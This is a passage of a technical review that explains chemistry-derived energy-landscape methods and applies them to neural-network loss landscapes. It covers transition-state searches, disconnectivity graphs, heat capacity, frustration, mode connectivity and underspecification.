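so each basin becomes a flat step in a staircase. The minima keep their heights, but the search no longer has to climb the slopes between them.

They tested the method on Lennard-Jones clusters of up to 110 atoms, in which a simple standard force acts between each pair. It found every lowest-energy structure then known and three new ones. With 38 atoms, four of five long runs found the lowest-energy structure, but with 75 atoms only four of 100 runs did, although each took 5,000 steps. The other 96 runs found the lowest-energy structure in a different family, based on the icosahedron, and never left it.

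Doye, Wales and Miller, in *Thermodynamics and the Global Optimization of Lennard-Jones clusters*, explain why the staircase helps in such cases. On the original landscape, the best structure is favoured only at temperatures too low for the cluster to cross the barriers. The staircase spreads the change in favoured structure over a wider range of temperatures, so the search has a reasonable chance of being in the best structure while it can still cross between structures. Even so, the 75-atom results show that a long search can miss the lowest minimum.

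### Finding the passes

A list of minima does not show how they connect, so the next step is to find the transition states. Trygubenko and Wales, in *A Doubly Nudged Elastic Band Method for Finding Transition States*, note that these are much harder to locate than minima, because the search has to find a point where the energy is at a maximum in one direction and a minimum in all the others.

A double-ended search takes two minima as its input. It draws a straight line between them and places a series of intermediate points, called images, along the line. For a neural network, each image is a complete set of weights, partway between the two trained networks. The straight line usually crosses higher ground than it needs to, so an optimiser moves the images downhill. Left alone they would slide down to the two ends, so imaginary springs connect each image $X_i$ to its neighbours, with energy

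$$\tilde{V} = \frac{k}{2}\sum_i |X_i - X_{i-1}|^2$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the springs.

Where the best path bends, the springs pull the chain across the inside of the corner. The slope of the landscape also still drags images away from the pass, where they are most needed. Nudging addresses both problems by applying to each image only the part of the slope's force that points sideways from the path and only the part of the spring force that points along it.

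Trygubenko and Wales found that this version became unstable when they combined it with L-BFGS, a fast minimiser that estimates curvature from its recent steps. They stabilised it by restoring the part of the sideways spring force that is at right angles to the landscape's sideways force. The resulting method, the doubly nudged elastic band, was up to about 100 times faster than earlier versions. It outputs every image that is higher in energy than both of its neighbours.

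These images are rough guesses at transition states. Eigenvector-following refines each one by climbing in the direction of lowest curvature while moving downhill in all the others. It stops when the slope is zero in every direction and exactly one curvature is negative.

Next, a program takes a small step off the pass on each side and goes downhill to find the two minima that the pass connects. These may not be the two minima where the search began. If the route between the original pair still has a gap, the program picks two nearby minima on different sides of the gap and runs another search between them.

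Repeating this many times builds a network whose nodes are minima and whose links are transition states. These networks become very large. Wales reports in *Decoding Heat Capacity Features from the Energy Landscape* that the database for the 13-atom cluster contains 1,441 minima and 21,161 transition states, and the one for 75 atoms contains 312,178 minima and 602,580 transition states. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) provides such networks for six small molecules, for testing machine-learned models of molecular energy.

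Many minima are copies of one another. Exchanging two identical atoms gives the same molecule, and exchanging two hidden units of a neural network, along with all their weights, gives the same function. If the units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the network's function unchanged. A network with one layer of six such units therefore has up to 720 × 64 = 46,080 copies of each minimum. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) recognise copies by their identical loss and count them once in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*.

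### Drawing the disconnectivity graph

Nobody can draw a surface with hundreds of dimensions, but a tree diagram can show the heights at which its minima become connected. *Defining and quantifying frustration in the energy landscape* (de Souza, Stevenson and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build one. At a given height, two minima belong to the same group if some route between them never rises above that height. As the height is raised in regular steps, groups merge and their branches join.

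Suppose that a survey has found four minima with losses of 0 (A), 0.1 (B), 0.2 (C) and 0.3 (D). The pass between A and C is at 0.3, the one between B and D is at 0.4, and the one between C and D is at 0.6. A direct pass between A and B is at 0.8. The disconnectivity graph is then:

```
loss

0.7              |
0.6        +-----+-----+
0.5        |           |
0.4        |        +--+--+
0.3     +--+--+     |     D
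0.2     |     C     |
0.1     |           B
0.0     A
```

Each branch ends at the loss of its minimum. B's branch ends at 0.1 and meets A's at 0.6, so the climb from B to A is 0.5. The direct pass at 0.8 does not appear because the route through D and C is lower. Horizontal positions have no meaning, so the graph does not show how far apart two minima are in weight space.

A and C form one group and B and D another, with a high ridge between them. Chemists call such groups funnels. The 13-atom cluster has a single funnel, and its graph looks like a palm tree, with short branches joining a central trunk that leads down to the lowest minimum. The 38-atom and 75-atom clusters have two funnels, which makes them hard for basin-hopping. In models of glass, the graph has many branches of similar depth separated by high barriers.

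A survey can miss passes as well as minima. If someone later found a pass between A and B at 0.2, the ridge between the two funnels would largely disappear. The barrier heights in a graph are therefore upper limits. To remove barriers that appeared only because a lower route had been missed, de Souza and colleagues ran extra searches until the lower part of each graph stopped changing.

### How wide is a basin?

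A minimum can be important because it is deep or because it is wide. Near a minimum $\alpha$, the loss is approximately

$$E(W) \approx E_\alpha + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{\kappa} \mu_i u_i^2$$

where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_\kappa$ are the Hessian's eigenvalues, $\kappa$ is the number of weights, and $u_i$ is the distance moved in direction $i$. This is the harmonic approximation. Small eigenvalues mean that one can move a long way before the loss rises much, so a convenient measure of the basin's volume is

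$$v_\alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu_1 \mu_2 \cdots \mu_\kappa}}$$

It measures width near the bottom, and the true basin may have quite a different shape further up.

When a network has many weights, small differences in curvature make large differences to the volume of a minimum. In a network with 20 weights, halving every eigenvalue makes the volume $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times larger. With 8,000 weights, reducing every eigenvalue by only 0.17% has about the same effect. Researchers dispute whether such wide, flat minima make a network more robust.

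### Deriving the heat capacity

To compare depth with width, imagine a network whose weights receive constant random kicks of strength $T$. If this went on long enough, the chance of finding the network at any particular setting $W$ would be proportional to $e^{-E(W)/T}$. This is the Boltzmann distribution, with $k_B$ set to 1. Adding up the chances across each basin gives the occupation of minimum $\alpha$:

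$$p_\alpha = \frac{v_\alpha e^{-E_\alpha/T}}{\sum_\gamma v_\gamma e^{-E_\gamma/T}}$$

At low $T$ the exponential dominates and the deepest minimum has nearly all the occupation. At high $T$ depth matters less, and wide basins gain. Differentiating this formula shows which minima gain as $T$ rises:

$$\frac{dp_\alpha}{dT} = \frac{p_\alpha}{T^2}\left(E_\alpha - \langle E \rangle\right)$$

where $\langle E \rangle = \sum_\gamma p_\gamma E_\gamma$ is the average loss of the occupied minima. Those above the average gain occupation, and those below it lose some.

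The heat capacity $C$ is the rate at which the average total loss increases with $T$. In the harmonic approximation, random motion within a basin adds $T/2$ for each of the $\kappa$ weights, so the average total is $\kappa T/2 + \langle E \rangle$. Differentiating, and using the previous equation, gives

$$C = \frac{\kappa}{2} + \sum_\alpha E_\alpha \frac{dp_\alpha}{dT} = \frac{\kappa}{2} + \frac{\langle E^2 \rangle - \langle E \rangle^2}{T^2}$$

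For a real molecule, the motion of the atoms adds another $\kappa/2$. Both $\kappa/2$ terms are constant, so any peak comes from the last term, which is large if the occupation is divided between minima with different losses.

Suppose there are only two minima. A has a loss of 0, and B has a loss of 0.1 and a basin 1,000 times larger. Their occupations are equal when $1000\,e^{-0.1/T} = 1$, so

$$T = \frac{0.1}{\ln 1000} \approx 0.0145$$

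With two minima, the varying part of the heat capacity is $(0.1/T)^2\, p_A\, p_B$:

| $T$ | Occupation of B | Heat capacity above the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 4% | 4.2 |
| 0.012 | 19% | 10.8 |
| 0.0134 | 36% | 12.9 |
| 0.0145 | 50% | 11.9 |
| 0.020 | 87% | 2.8 |

The peak is at about 0.0134, slightly below the temperature of equal occupation. The product $p_A p_B$ is largest when the occupations are equal, but dividing by $T^2$ moves the peak to a lower temperature. If the basins had the same volume, B would not reach half the occupation at any temperature.

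### Why a peak looks like a change of phase

When ice melts, added heat turns it into water without making it warmer. The energy of the ice and water together therefore rises steeply over a very narrow temperature range, and a peak in the heat capacity means just such a rise. Ice, like A in the example, has the lower energy, while water, like B, has far more possible arrangements. A cluster of a few dozen atoms can spend time in both solid and liquid forms over a range of temperatures, so its heat capacity has a rounded peak instead of a sharp jump.

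The equation for $dp_\alpha/dT$ also identifies the minima responsible for a peak. Wales used this to colour minima in disconnectivity graphs red if they lose occupation and blue if they gain it. At the peak at $k_BT = 0.082$, the 75-atom cluster changes from one solid packing to another, and a single minimum loses occupation to 19 others. The cluster melts at the second peak, at $k_BT = 0.291$, and a large fraction of the known minima are involved.

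This analysis needs only losses and volumes, so it works for neural networks even though they have no known equivalent of solid and liquid phases. A peak indicates that one group of trained networks replaces another as $T$ changes, though the change need not resemble melting. The two groups may make different kinds of mistakes. Wales found that one peak for a small medical network came from a single very wide minimum, much like B.

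The harmonic approximation is least reliable for that kind of minimum, because it can assign a basin far more volume than it has when a curvature is close to zero. Even for the 13-atom cluster, it puts the melting peak at too high a temperature. Ballard and colleagues therefore use such peaks to find unusual minima, but don't rely on the exact temperatures.

Barriers do not appear in the heat capacity. Suppose A and B are separated by a pass at 0.6, as in the graph above. At $T = 0.0145$, A and B would eventually have equal occupations, but the exponential factor for climbing from A to the pass is $10^{-18}$, so a network that started in A would stay there in practice.

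### Measuring frustration

Chemists call a landscape frustrated if it has several low minima with high barriers between them, so that a system is likely to get stuck before it reaches the lowest one. De Souza and colleagues turned this into a number:

$$\tilde{f}(T) = \sum_{\alpha \neq 0} \frac{p_\alpha}{1 - p_0} \cdot \frac{E_\alpha^\dagger - E_0}{E_\alpha - E_0}$$

Here 0 labels the lowest minimum, and $E_\alpha^\dagger$ is the highest point on the easiest route from minimum $\alpha$ to the lowest minimum. The second fraction compares the height of that point with the height of minimum $\alpha$. In the four-minimum graph, this fraction is 6 for B, 1.5 for C and 2 for D. B is the worst trap because it is nearly as low as A but separated from it by a high ridge.

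The first fraction weights each minimum by its share of the occupation outside the lowest minimum. Without the division by $1 - p_0$, the index would fall towards zero at low temperatures just because the lowest minimum held nearly all the occupation, even though escape from the other minima was becoming harder.

The index was above 100 for tightly packed soft spheres, up to about 50 for models of glass and other frustrated systems, and lowest for clusters with a single funnel. The team regards only differences of an order of magnitude as meaningful, partly because the index depends on how thoroughly someone has searched the landscape.

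For a neural network, low frustration suggests that training will tend to reach the same solution from different random starts, while the starting point probably matters more when frustration is high. Niroomand and colleagues point out that high frustration is not necessarily bad, because combining several different good solutions can be useful.

### What the method requires, and how far it scales

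The standard searches need a loss with continuous first and second derivatives, which networks of tanh units provide. The slope of a ReLU network can jump, so the standard searches do not apply directly. Researchers have adapted them to some losses without smooth derivatives, including those of a clustering method.

The searches also work best if no direction is completely flat. A molecule can move or rotate as a whole without changing its energy, and chemists know how to remove those directions from the calculation. In a softmax classifier, adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which creates a flat direction in weight space. A flat direction has a Hessian eigenvalue of zero, which would make the formula for basin volume infinite. Regularisation removes this direction if it applies to every weight, including each unit's bias, which is why Mehta and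 colleagues regularised them all. The resulting map describes the regularised loss, and it may look quite different for another value of $\lambda$ because a larger $\lambda$ also reduces the number of minima.

Some directions are still nearly flat. In a network with one hidden unit, Mehta and colleagues found a minimum and a neighbouring transition state whose losses differed by only about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$. To be sure which minima each transition state connected, they had to use exact second derivatives and much stricter convergence criteria.

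Second derivatives become harder to compute and store as networks grow. A Hessian for 10,000 weights has 100 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store. The chest X-ray network had about seven million weights, so its Hessian would have 49 trillion entries and take up nearly 200 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Some versions of eigenvector-following avoid calculating the full Hessian, but the volume formula needs all its eigenvalues. The number of minima also tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, so faster computers alone would not make a complete survey possible.

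Niroomand and colleagues put the practical limit for mapping a full landscape at perhaps 10,000 variables. Ballard and colleagues came close to it with a digit-recognition network of roughly 8,000 weights, and they used only 1,000 training images so that the search for transition states would converge. Methods that need less computation can examine parts of larger landscapes. For example, *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) uses the regularisation term to find paths between good solutions. Modern language models have billions of weights, too many for a full map, so the case for the method depends on whether patterns in small networks also hold in large ones.

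## What landscape surveys of neural networks have found

Landscape surveys of neural networks work in weight space. They compare the networks that the same training data could have produced, and do not directly show how any one of them responds to a new input. Most of the thorough surveys cover networks with fewer than 100 weights and find many separate minima. Work on much larger networks has found almost no barriers between separately trained solutions, which seems at first to contradict the surveys.

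### Networks with one hidden layer

Ballard and colleagues trained small networks to predict the final shape of the three-atom cluster. Each network received the three starting distances between the atoms and chose among four outcomes: the triangle, or one of three lines, each with a different atom in the middle.

| Hidden units | Weights | Minima found | Transition states found |
|---|---|---|---|
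| 3 | 28 | 162 | 1,504 |
| 4 | 36 | 2,559 | 10,112 |
| 5 | 44 | 4,752 | 18,779 |
| 6 | 52 | 19,045 | 34,052 |

Adding three hidden units multiplied the number of known minima by almost 120 and lowered the loss of the best fit. These counts are lower limits. The number of transition states per minimum falls from 9.3 at the top of the table to 1.8 at the bottom, whereas Mehta and colleagues, who searched smaller networks almost exhaustively, found that this ratio rises with the number of hidden units. The two tasks differ, but the searches of the larger networks probably missed a bigger share of the transition states. If so, some of the barriers in the larger networks' graphs are too high.

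The heat capacity of the smallest network had several peaks. The peak at the lowest temperature, near 0.2, came from competition between the two minima with the lowest loss. The largest peak, near 20, appeared only when the calculation included the 153rd minimum in order of loss. That minimum had one almost flat direction, so the peak's exact temperature means little.

More weights do not necessarily make a landscape harder to search. Ballard's team also fitted a formula with five adjustable numbers, two sine waves multiplied by a decaying exponential, to 100 noisy points. They found 89 minima, but only the lowest fitted the data well, and the next best had a loss about ten times higher. Their digit-recognition network had roughly 8,000 weights, but its 142 known minima formed a single funnel, with losses in a narrow band. At each one, the network misclassified between 13.3% and 16.2% of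 the test images, so the choice of minimum would hardly affect its accuracy. Getting from one minimum to another meant crossing 3.2 transition states on average, compared with 6.1 for the formula.

Mehta's team studied an even simpler task, the exclusive-or (XOR) function, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network trains on all four possible inputs. With one or two hidden units, the network got some inputs wrong at some minima. With three or more, it fitted all four at every minimum except one where all the weights were zero. The differences in loss between minima also became tiny. Going from two hidden units to three shrank the vertical scale of the disconnectivity graph by a factor of 5,000. A graph with many branches can therefore represent a set of almost equally good networks.

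### Changing the data and the loss

Chitturi, Verpoort and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective: new insights from loss function landscapes of neural networks*, returned to the three-atom cluster but gave the network only two of the three distances, so even a perfect network would sometimes be wrong. Their network had ten hidden units and 74 weights, and they trained it on 1,000 examples. They found that more varied data gave the network more competing ways to fit them. When the atoms' starting positions came from a large cube, there were 122 minima and 592 transition states. With a cube of about one-sixteenth the volume, there were 6 minima and 20 transition states.

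The team then replaced some of the training labels for the large cube with wrong ones and tested every minimum on correctly labelled data:

| Wrong labels | Minima | Average test AUC | Standard deviation between minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 122 | 0.733 | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 266 | 0.726 | 0.0043 |
| 50% | 394 | 0.699 | 0.0083 |
| 100% | 490 | 0.340 | 0.013 |

The networks performed well even when half the training labels were wrong. With four possible answers, the correct label is still the most common one for a given kind of input, so a small network can learn the pattern and ignore much of the noise. When every label is wrong, the network learns to avoid the correct answer, and its AUC falls below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

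An earlier theory, based on a model of disordered magnets called a spin glass, predicted that the minima of large networks would have losses in a narrow band just above the lowest one and perform about equally well. Chitturi and colleagues found such a band with clean labels but not when many labels were wrong. In a sample of minima for the digit network, the standard deviation of the test AUC likewise rose from 0.010 with clean labels to 0.061 with 75% of them wrong. The cluster networks' landscapes had a single funnel at every error rate, including 100%, so a funnel can make a low loss easy to reach even when wrong labels make the solution poor.

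The choice of loss matters too. Developers often judge a classifier by its AUC but train it on cross-entropy, the standard loss that rewards high probabilities for the right answers. They cannot train on the AUC directly because it depends only on the order of the scores. It jumps when two cases swap places and is flat everywhere else. Niroomand, Cafolla and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the area under the curve loss function landscape*, replaced each jump with a steep but smooth curve:

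$$A(W) = \frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(p_i-p_j)}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the $N_+$ positive cases and $j$ over the $N_-$ negative ones, and $p$ is the network's predicted probability that a case is positive. A larger $\beta$ makes the steps sharper. Training maximises $A$.

On an artificial dataset of interlocking spirals, the team found 13,948 minima for the AUC loss and 1,903 for cross-entropy. The best test AUCs were 0.81 and 0.77, respectively. The cross-entropy landscape was a funnel, while the AUC landscape was broad and resembled that of a glass. The team's explanation is that cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities, whereas all scores in the same order have the same AUC, so many more solutions are equally good. An earlier one-week search with the AUC loss found only 4,202 minima, less than a third of the later total, so differences between surveys can partly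 reflect how long people searched.

### Deeper networks

To isolate the effect of depth, Chitturi and colleagues compared networks with different numbers of hidden layers but about the same number of weights:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Minima, 1,000 examples | Transition states, 1,000 examples | Minima, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 122 | 592 | – |
| 2 | 69 | 3,630 | 3,197 | 65,591 |
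| 3 | 72 | 13,298 | 20,777 | 193,036 |

Both extra layers and fewer examples increased the number of minima. The map of the two-layer network with 1,000 examples is incomplete. It has 3,630 minima but only 3,197 transition states, and each transition state joins at most two minima, so the map must consist of at least 433 separate pieces.

In *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks*, Verpoort, Lee and Wales (2020) found that shallow networks, and networks with plenty of data, have funnelled loss landscapes. Deep networks with little data have many more minima, but these have similar losses and low barriers between them, whereas the barriers in a glass are high. They argue that this is why ordinary training reaches good solutions in deep networks despite the enormous number of minima.

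Chitturi's team suspected that deeper networks have more minima because their connections are more local. In molecules, short-range forces usually produce more minima than long-range ones. The team tested the idea in a one-layer network by arranging the units along a line and keeping only the connections between near neighbours. With two or three neighbours per unit, the network had many more minima than the fully connected one. With one neighbour per unit, it had only two minima, both poor, probably because more than half of the adjustable weights were gone. When the team also halved the number of hidden units and weakened the regularisation, the locally connected networks began to develop smaller funnels within the main one.

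Theory has given the opposite answer about depth. Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, analysed a spin-glass model and found that, for a fixed number of parameters, deeper networks have fewer stationary points, the places where the slope is zero. The model is a simplification, but part of the disagreement may come from how people count. Niroomand and Wales (2023), in *Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give a formula for the number of equivalent copies of a weight setting in a network of tanh units:

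$$|\mathcal{G}| = \prod_{l=1}^{H} n_l!\,2^{n_l}$$

where $H$ is the number of hidden layers and $n_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$. Chitturi's network with one layer of ten units has about 3.7 billion copies of a typical minimum. The one with two layers of five has 15 million, and the one with three layers of four has 57 million. If the survey counted each set of copies once, as Mehta's did, the totals including copies are roughly 450 billion, 54 billion and 750 billion. The hundredfold increase from one layer to three then shrinks to less than double, and the two-layer network has the fewest. These totals are rough, because a minimum with idle or identical units has fewer copies, but they show how much the trend depends on the counting rule.

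Studies disagree on how a network's width affects the number of minima. The surveys of XOR and of the three-atom cluster found more minima as hidden units were added, while *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures* (2019) reports that wider hidden layers reduce the number of local minima. That work samples the loss surface instead of trying to list every stationary point, so it could easily miss minima with small basins. The number of minima is therefore a poor way to compare architectures unless the searches and counting rules match.

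### Weights that a funnel's minima share

Chemists sometimes characterise a funnel by a structural feature that its minima share. Niroomand and Wales looked for a similar feature in neural networks. They first chose one representative from each set of equivalent copies of a minimum, then divided the minima into the groups that appear in a disconnectivity graph. They called a weight conserved if its standard deviation within a group was below 0.01.

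In a small network that detected credit card fraud from 29 inputs, the funnel containing the best minimum had three conserved weights, all connected to the same input. Scrambling these weights lowered the best AUC from about 0.95 to 0.76, while scrambling three randomly chosen weights by the same amount lowered it to about 0.90 on average. The conserved weights therefore mattered considerably to the network's predictions. The test covered only one funnel in one network. What the input measured is unknown because the dataset is anonymous. On a second, artificial dataset, the conserved weights differed between groups of minima.

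### Regularisation and nested phases

As the regularisation strength $\lambda$ increases, minima and neighbouring transition states merge in pairs and vanish, a process mathematicians call a fold catastrophe. The remaining barriers from lower to higher minima generally grow. In Mehta's XOR network with six hidden units, only two useful minima remained at $\lambda = 0.01$. One used all six units and the other used only three. The penalty also lowered the network's probabilities for the right answers to between 0.85 and 0.91, from at least 0.99 when $\lambda$ was 0.001 or less.

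Too strong a penalty stops the network from learning. In the spiral experiment, the best test AUC with cross-entropy was 0.77 at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ but 0.5, no better than chance, at $\lambda = 0.1$.

A tiny example shows why learning can stop abruptly. Consider a chain of linear units, one per layer, that should output 1 when its input is 1. Its output $p$ is the product of its $D$ weights. The smallest possible sum of squared weights for a positive output $p$ is $Dp^{2/D}$, so the lowest loss for that output is

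$$E(p) = (1-p)^2 + \lambda D\,p^{2/D}$$

A chain with one hidden layer has two weights, and a chain with two hidden layers has three. Minimising $E$ gives these outputs:

| $\lambda$ | Best output, one hidden layer | Best output, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

As $\lambda$ increases, the best output falls gradually to zero with one hidden layer, but with two it jumps from 0.5 to 0 at $\lambda \approx 0.397$. The penalty $p^{2/3}$ rises so steeply near zero that setting all weights to zero is always a local minimum, separated from the useful solution by a barrier. The jump occurs where the two solutions have equal loss. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) proved more generally that the transition is continuous with one hidden layer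 and abrupt with more.

*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, from December 2025, varies the penalty strength $\lambda$ to study the stages between full learning and none. It distinguishes the error, which measures mistakes on the data, from the loss, which adds the penalty to the error. Changing $\lambda$ moves the lowest point of the loss through the error landscape, and the paper links the resulting transitions to saddle points. In experiments with handwritten digits, networks on either side of a transition recognised different sets of digits. The basins form a hierarchy by accuracy, which the paper compares to phases of matter.

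Here $\lambda$ is the control parameter, and accuracy can serve as an order parameter. But the transitions happen because training finds new weights for each value of $\lambda$, so an unfamiliar image cannot cause one in a released network with fixed weights. The study shows that abilities can disappear in groups as the weights change, which might matter when developers compress or retrain a network.

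### Barriers that vanish in larger networks

In 2018, two groups looked for paths between separately trained image classifiers. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues) used a version of the nudged elastic band, a method from chemistry. It found continuous paths along which the loss hardly rose for modern deep networks trained on the CIFAR photographs. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues) found that two straight segments were often enough to form such a path. Researchers call the existence of these low-loss paths mode connectivity.

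The straight line between two such networks usually crosses a region of high loss, but the surveys also look for curved routes, so this cannot explain why they find barriers. Network size is a more likely explanation. Draxler's team found lower barriers in deeper and wider networks, and a small example shows how an extra unit can remove a barrier.

Suppose a network has one linear hidden unit, with an incoming weight $a$ and an outgoing weight $b$, and should output 1 when its input is 1. It does this when $a = b = 1$ and when $a = b = -1$. Any path between these settings passes through a point where $a$ or $b$ is zero. The output there is 0, and the squared error is 1.

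Now add a second unit whose weights are both zero. It can gradually take over the first unit's work:

$$a_1 = b_1 = \sqrt{1-t}, \qquad a_2 = b_2 = \sqrt{t}$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the output $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$ stays at 1. The first unit's weights are then zero, so they can grow back with both signs reversed while the second unit's weights shrink to zero. The sum of the squared weights is 2 throughout, so regularisation does not create a barrier either, and adding one spare unit has reduced the barrier from 1 to 0.

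Adding hidden units can also turn minima into saddle points. Mehta and colleagues proved that if a network is at a stationary point, adding a hidden unit with all its weights at zero gives a stationary point of the larger network, though not necessarily a minimum. Two hidden units are enough to solve XOR, but in a network with six, the two-unit solution is a saddle point with four downhill directions.

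Wide and deep networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, which researchers call overparameterisation. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018) compares the limit of a network's capacity to the density at which loose particles jam into a rigid pile. A network past this limit cannot satisfy all its training examples, while one within it has enough freedom to avoid getting stuck in poor minima. Verpoort's low barriers are consistent with this, since reducing the amount of data also leaves more weights per example. The small surveys and the work on large networks therefore agree more than their main results suggest.

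If a network has enough spare weights, the solutions that fit its training data perfectly can form a continuous valley. *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* describes conditions under which the zero-loss solutions of an unregularised network may all lie in one such valley. Regularisation penalises large weights, which can turn the valley's level floor into a row of separate minima. Some of the minima that the chemists count in regularised networks may therefore be slight dips in a valley that a path search would treat as flat. Even if the valley is connected, ordinary downhill training may not be able to move along it from one good solution to another.

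Symmetry accounts for much of the remaining difference. Two networks can compute nearly the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and the straight line between them then mixes units that have different roles. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered one network's units to match the other's before drawing the line. This removed the barrier entirely for some wide image classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10. It worked less well for narrow networks, and the team also constructed a case in which no reordering helps.

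Poor connections can also persist in modern architectures. For *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021), Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes with different settings, then measured the curvature around each solution and the connections between solutions. They found poorly connected landscapes when networks were small or the data were low-quality. The result for low-quality data matches the wide spread of solutions in Chitturi's experiments with wrong labels.

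Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) built on this classification in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*. They assembled 12 model zoos, which are collections of trained networks for other researchers to study. The zoos cover images, language and scientific problems, and the team chose training settings to produce networks in all the known phases. A phase here is a range of settings that gives networks with similar curvature and connectivity, whereas the phases in the December 2025 study differ in what a network has learned. Early experiments with the zoos suggest that a network's phase affects how well it adapts to a new task and whether averaging its weights with another network's is useful.

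Theory has also moved towards describing landscapes with many minima and easy routes between them. *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes* (2025) models the loss as a surface that is rough at many scales, where minima form clusters with low barriers between minima in the same cluster. In the model, training drifts towards large, smooth regions with well-connected flat minima. The model reproduces several features of real training, but it assumes a particular kind of landscape, so it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

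### From thousands of weights to billions

The largest network in these surveys has about 8,000 weights, and its map covers only a sample of the minima. A language model with eight billion weights is a million times larger. Extrapolating the number of minima to that size would be meaningless, because even whether the number rises or falls with network width depends on the method used. The surveys also use fully connected networks with tanh units, while language models use transformers.

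A large language model may not be at a minimum. In the surveys, an optimiser runs until the slope is almost zero, to within about $10^{-10}$ in Niroomand's work on the AUC. Developers of large models generally stop when further training is no longer worth the cost, often while the loss is still falling slowly. A model that is not at a minimum has no basin floor from which to measure a barrier, and the harmonic formula for a basin's volume does not apply. Chitturi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to locate even one minimum of a very large network, and call for tests of whether their trends with depth, data and wrong labels continue as networks grow.

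Small surveys can still refute general claims. A single XOR network with a useless minimum is enough to disprove the idea that regularised networks never have bad minima. Small surveys can also suggest what to measure in larger networks, such as whether separately trained solutions become less alike as the labels get worse.

For a network with billions of weights, searching for paths between trained models is more practical than mapping the whole landscape. Any path gives only an upper limit on the barrier between two models, so researchers can show that two large models are well connected much more easily than they can show that a barrier separates them.

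## What the shape of the landscape says about behaviour on novel inputs

Niroomand and colleagues warn that the loss landscape alone cannot show how a network will handle unseen data. An image outside the training set does not affect the training loss, so two networks with the same training loss can give opposite answers for that image.

Any inference from the landscape to behaviour on novel inputs therefore needs a further link. Researchers have proposed several, and the best known is the flatness of a minimum.

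### Equally good minima can disagree

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) with a model of an epidemic that has only two adjustable numbers. One is the infection rate $\beta$, and the other is the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate

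$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

so early case counts determine this difference but neither number separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that cases are growing at 0.1 per day. A rate of 0.2 with 10 infectious days fits, and so does a rate of 0.6 with 2 infectious days. In this model, the share of the population infected at the peak is

$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}, \qquad R = \beta D$$

which gives 15% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second.

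In the training loss landscape, all the pairs with the same growth rate lie along the flat floor of one valley, so no barrier separates a forecast of 15% from one of 1.5%. Conversely, a high barrier may separate copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units, even though they behave identically on every input. The height of the barrier between two solutions is therefore a poor guide to how differently they will behave on new inputs.

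D'Amour's team call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To look for this in image classifiers, they trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. They also took a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images and gave it its final training 30 times. They then tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily degraded versions, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The figures are average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

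| Test images | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary photographs and 11 points on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted which copies would be most accurate on the degraded ones.

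Individual answers varied more than the averages. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. Part of that increase comes from the choice of objects, because the copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs of the kinds of object in ObjectNet. Low accuracy also makes more disagreement possible, since two networks can be wrong in different ways. But random errors alone would rarely make the copies' ObjectNet accuracies vary as much as they did, so some copies were probably better at the task. The larger network's copies disagreed less, on 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of those in ObjectNet. These networks are from 2020, and the gap may be smaller in newer ones.

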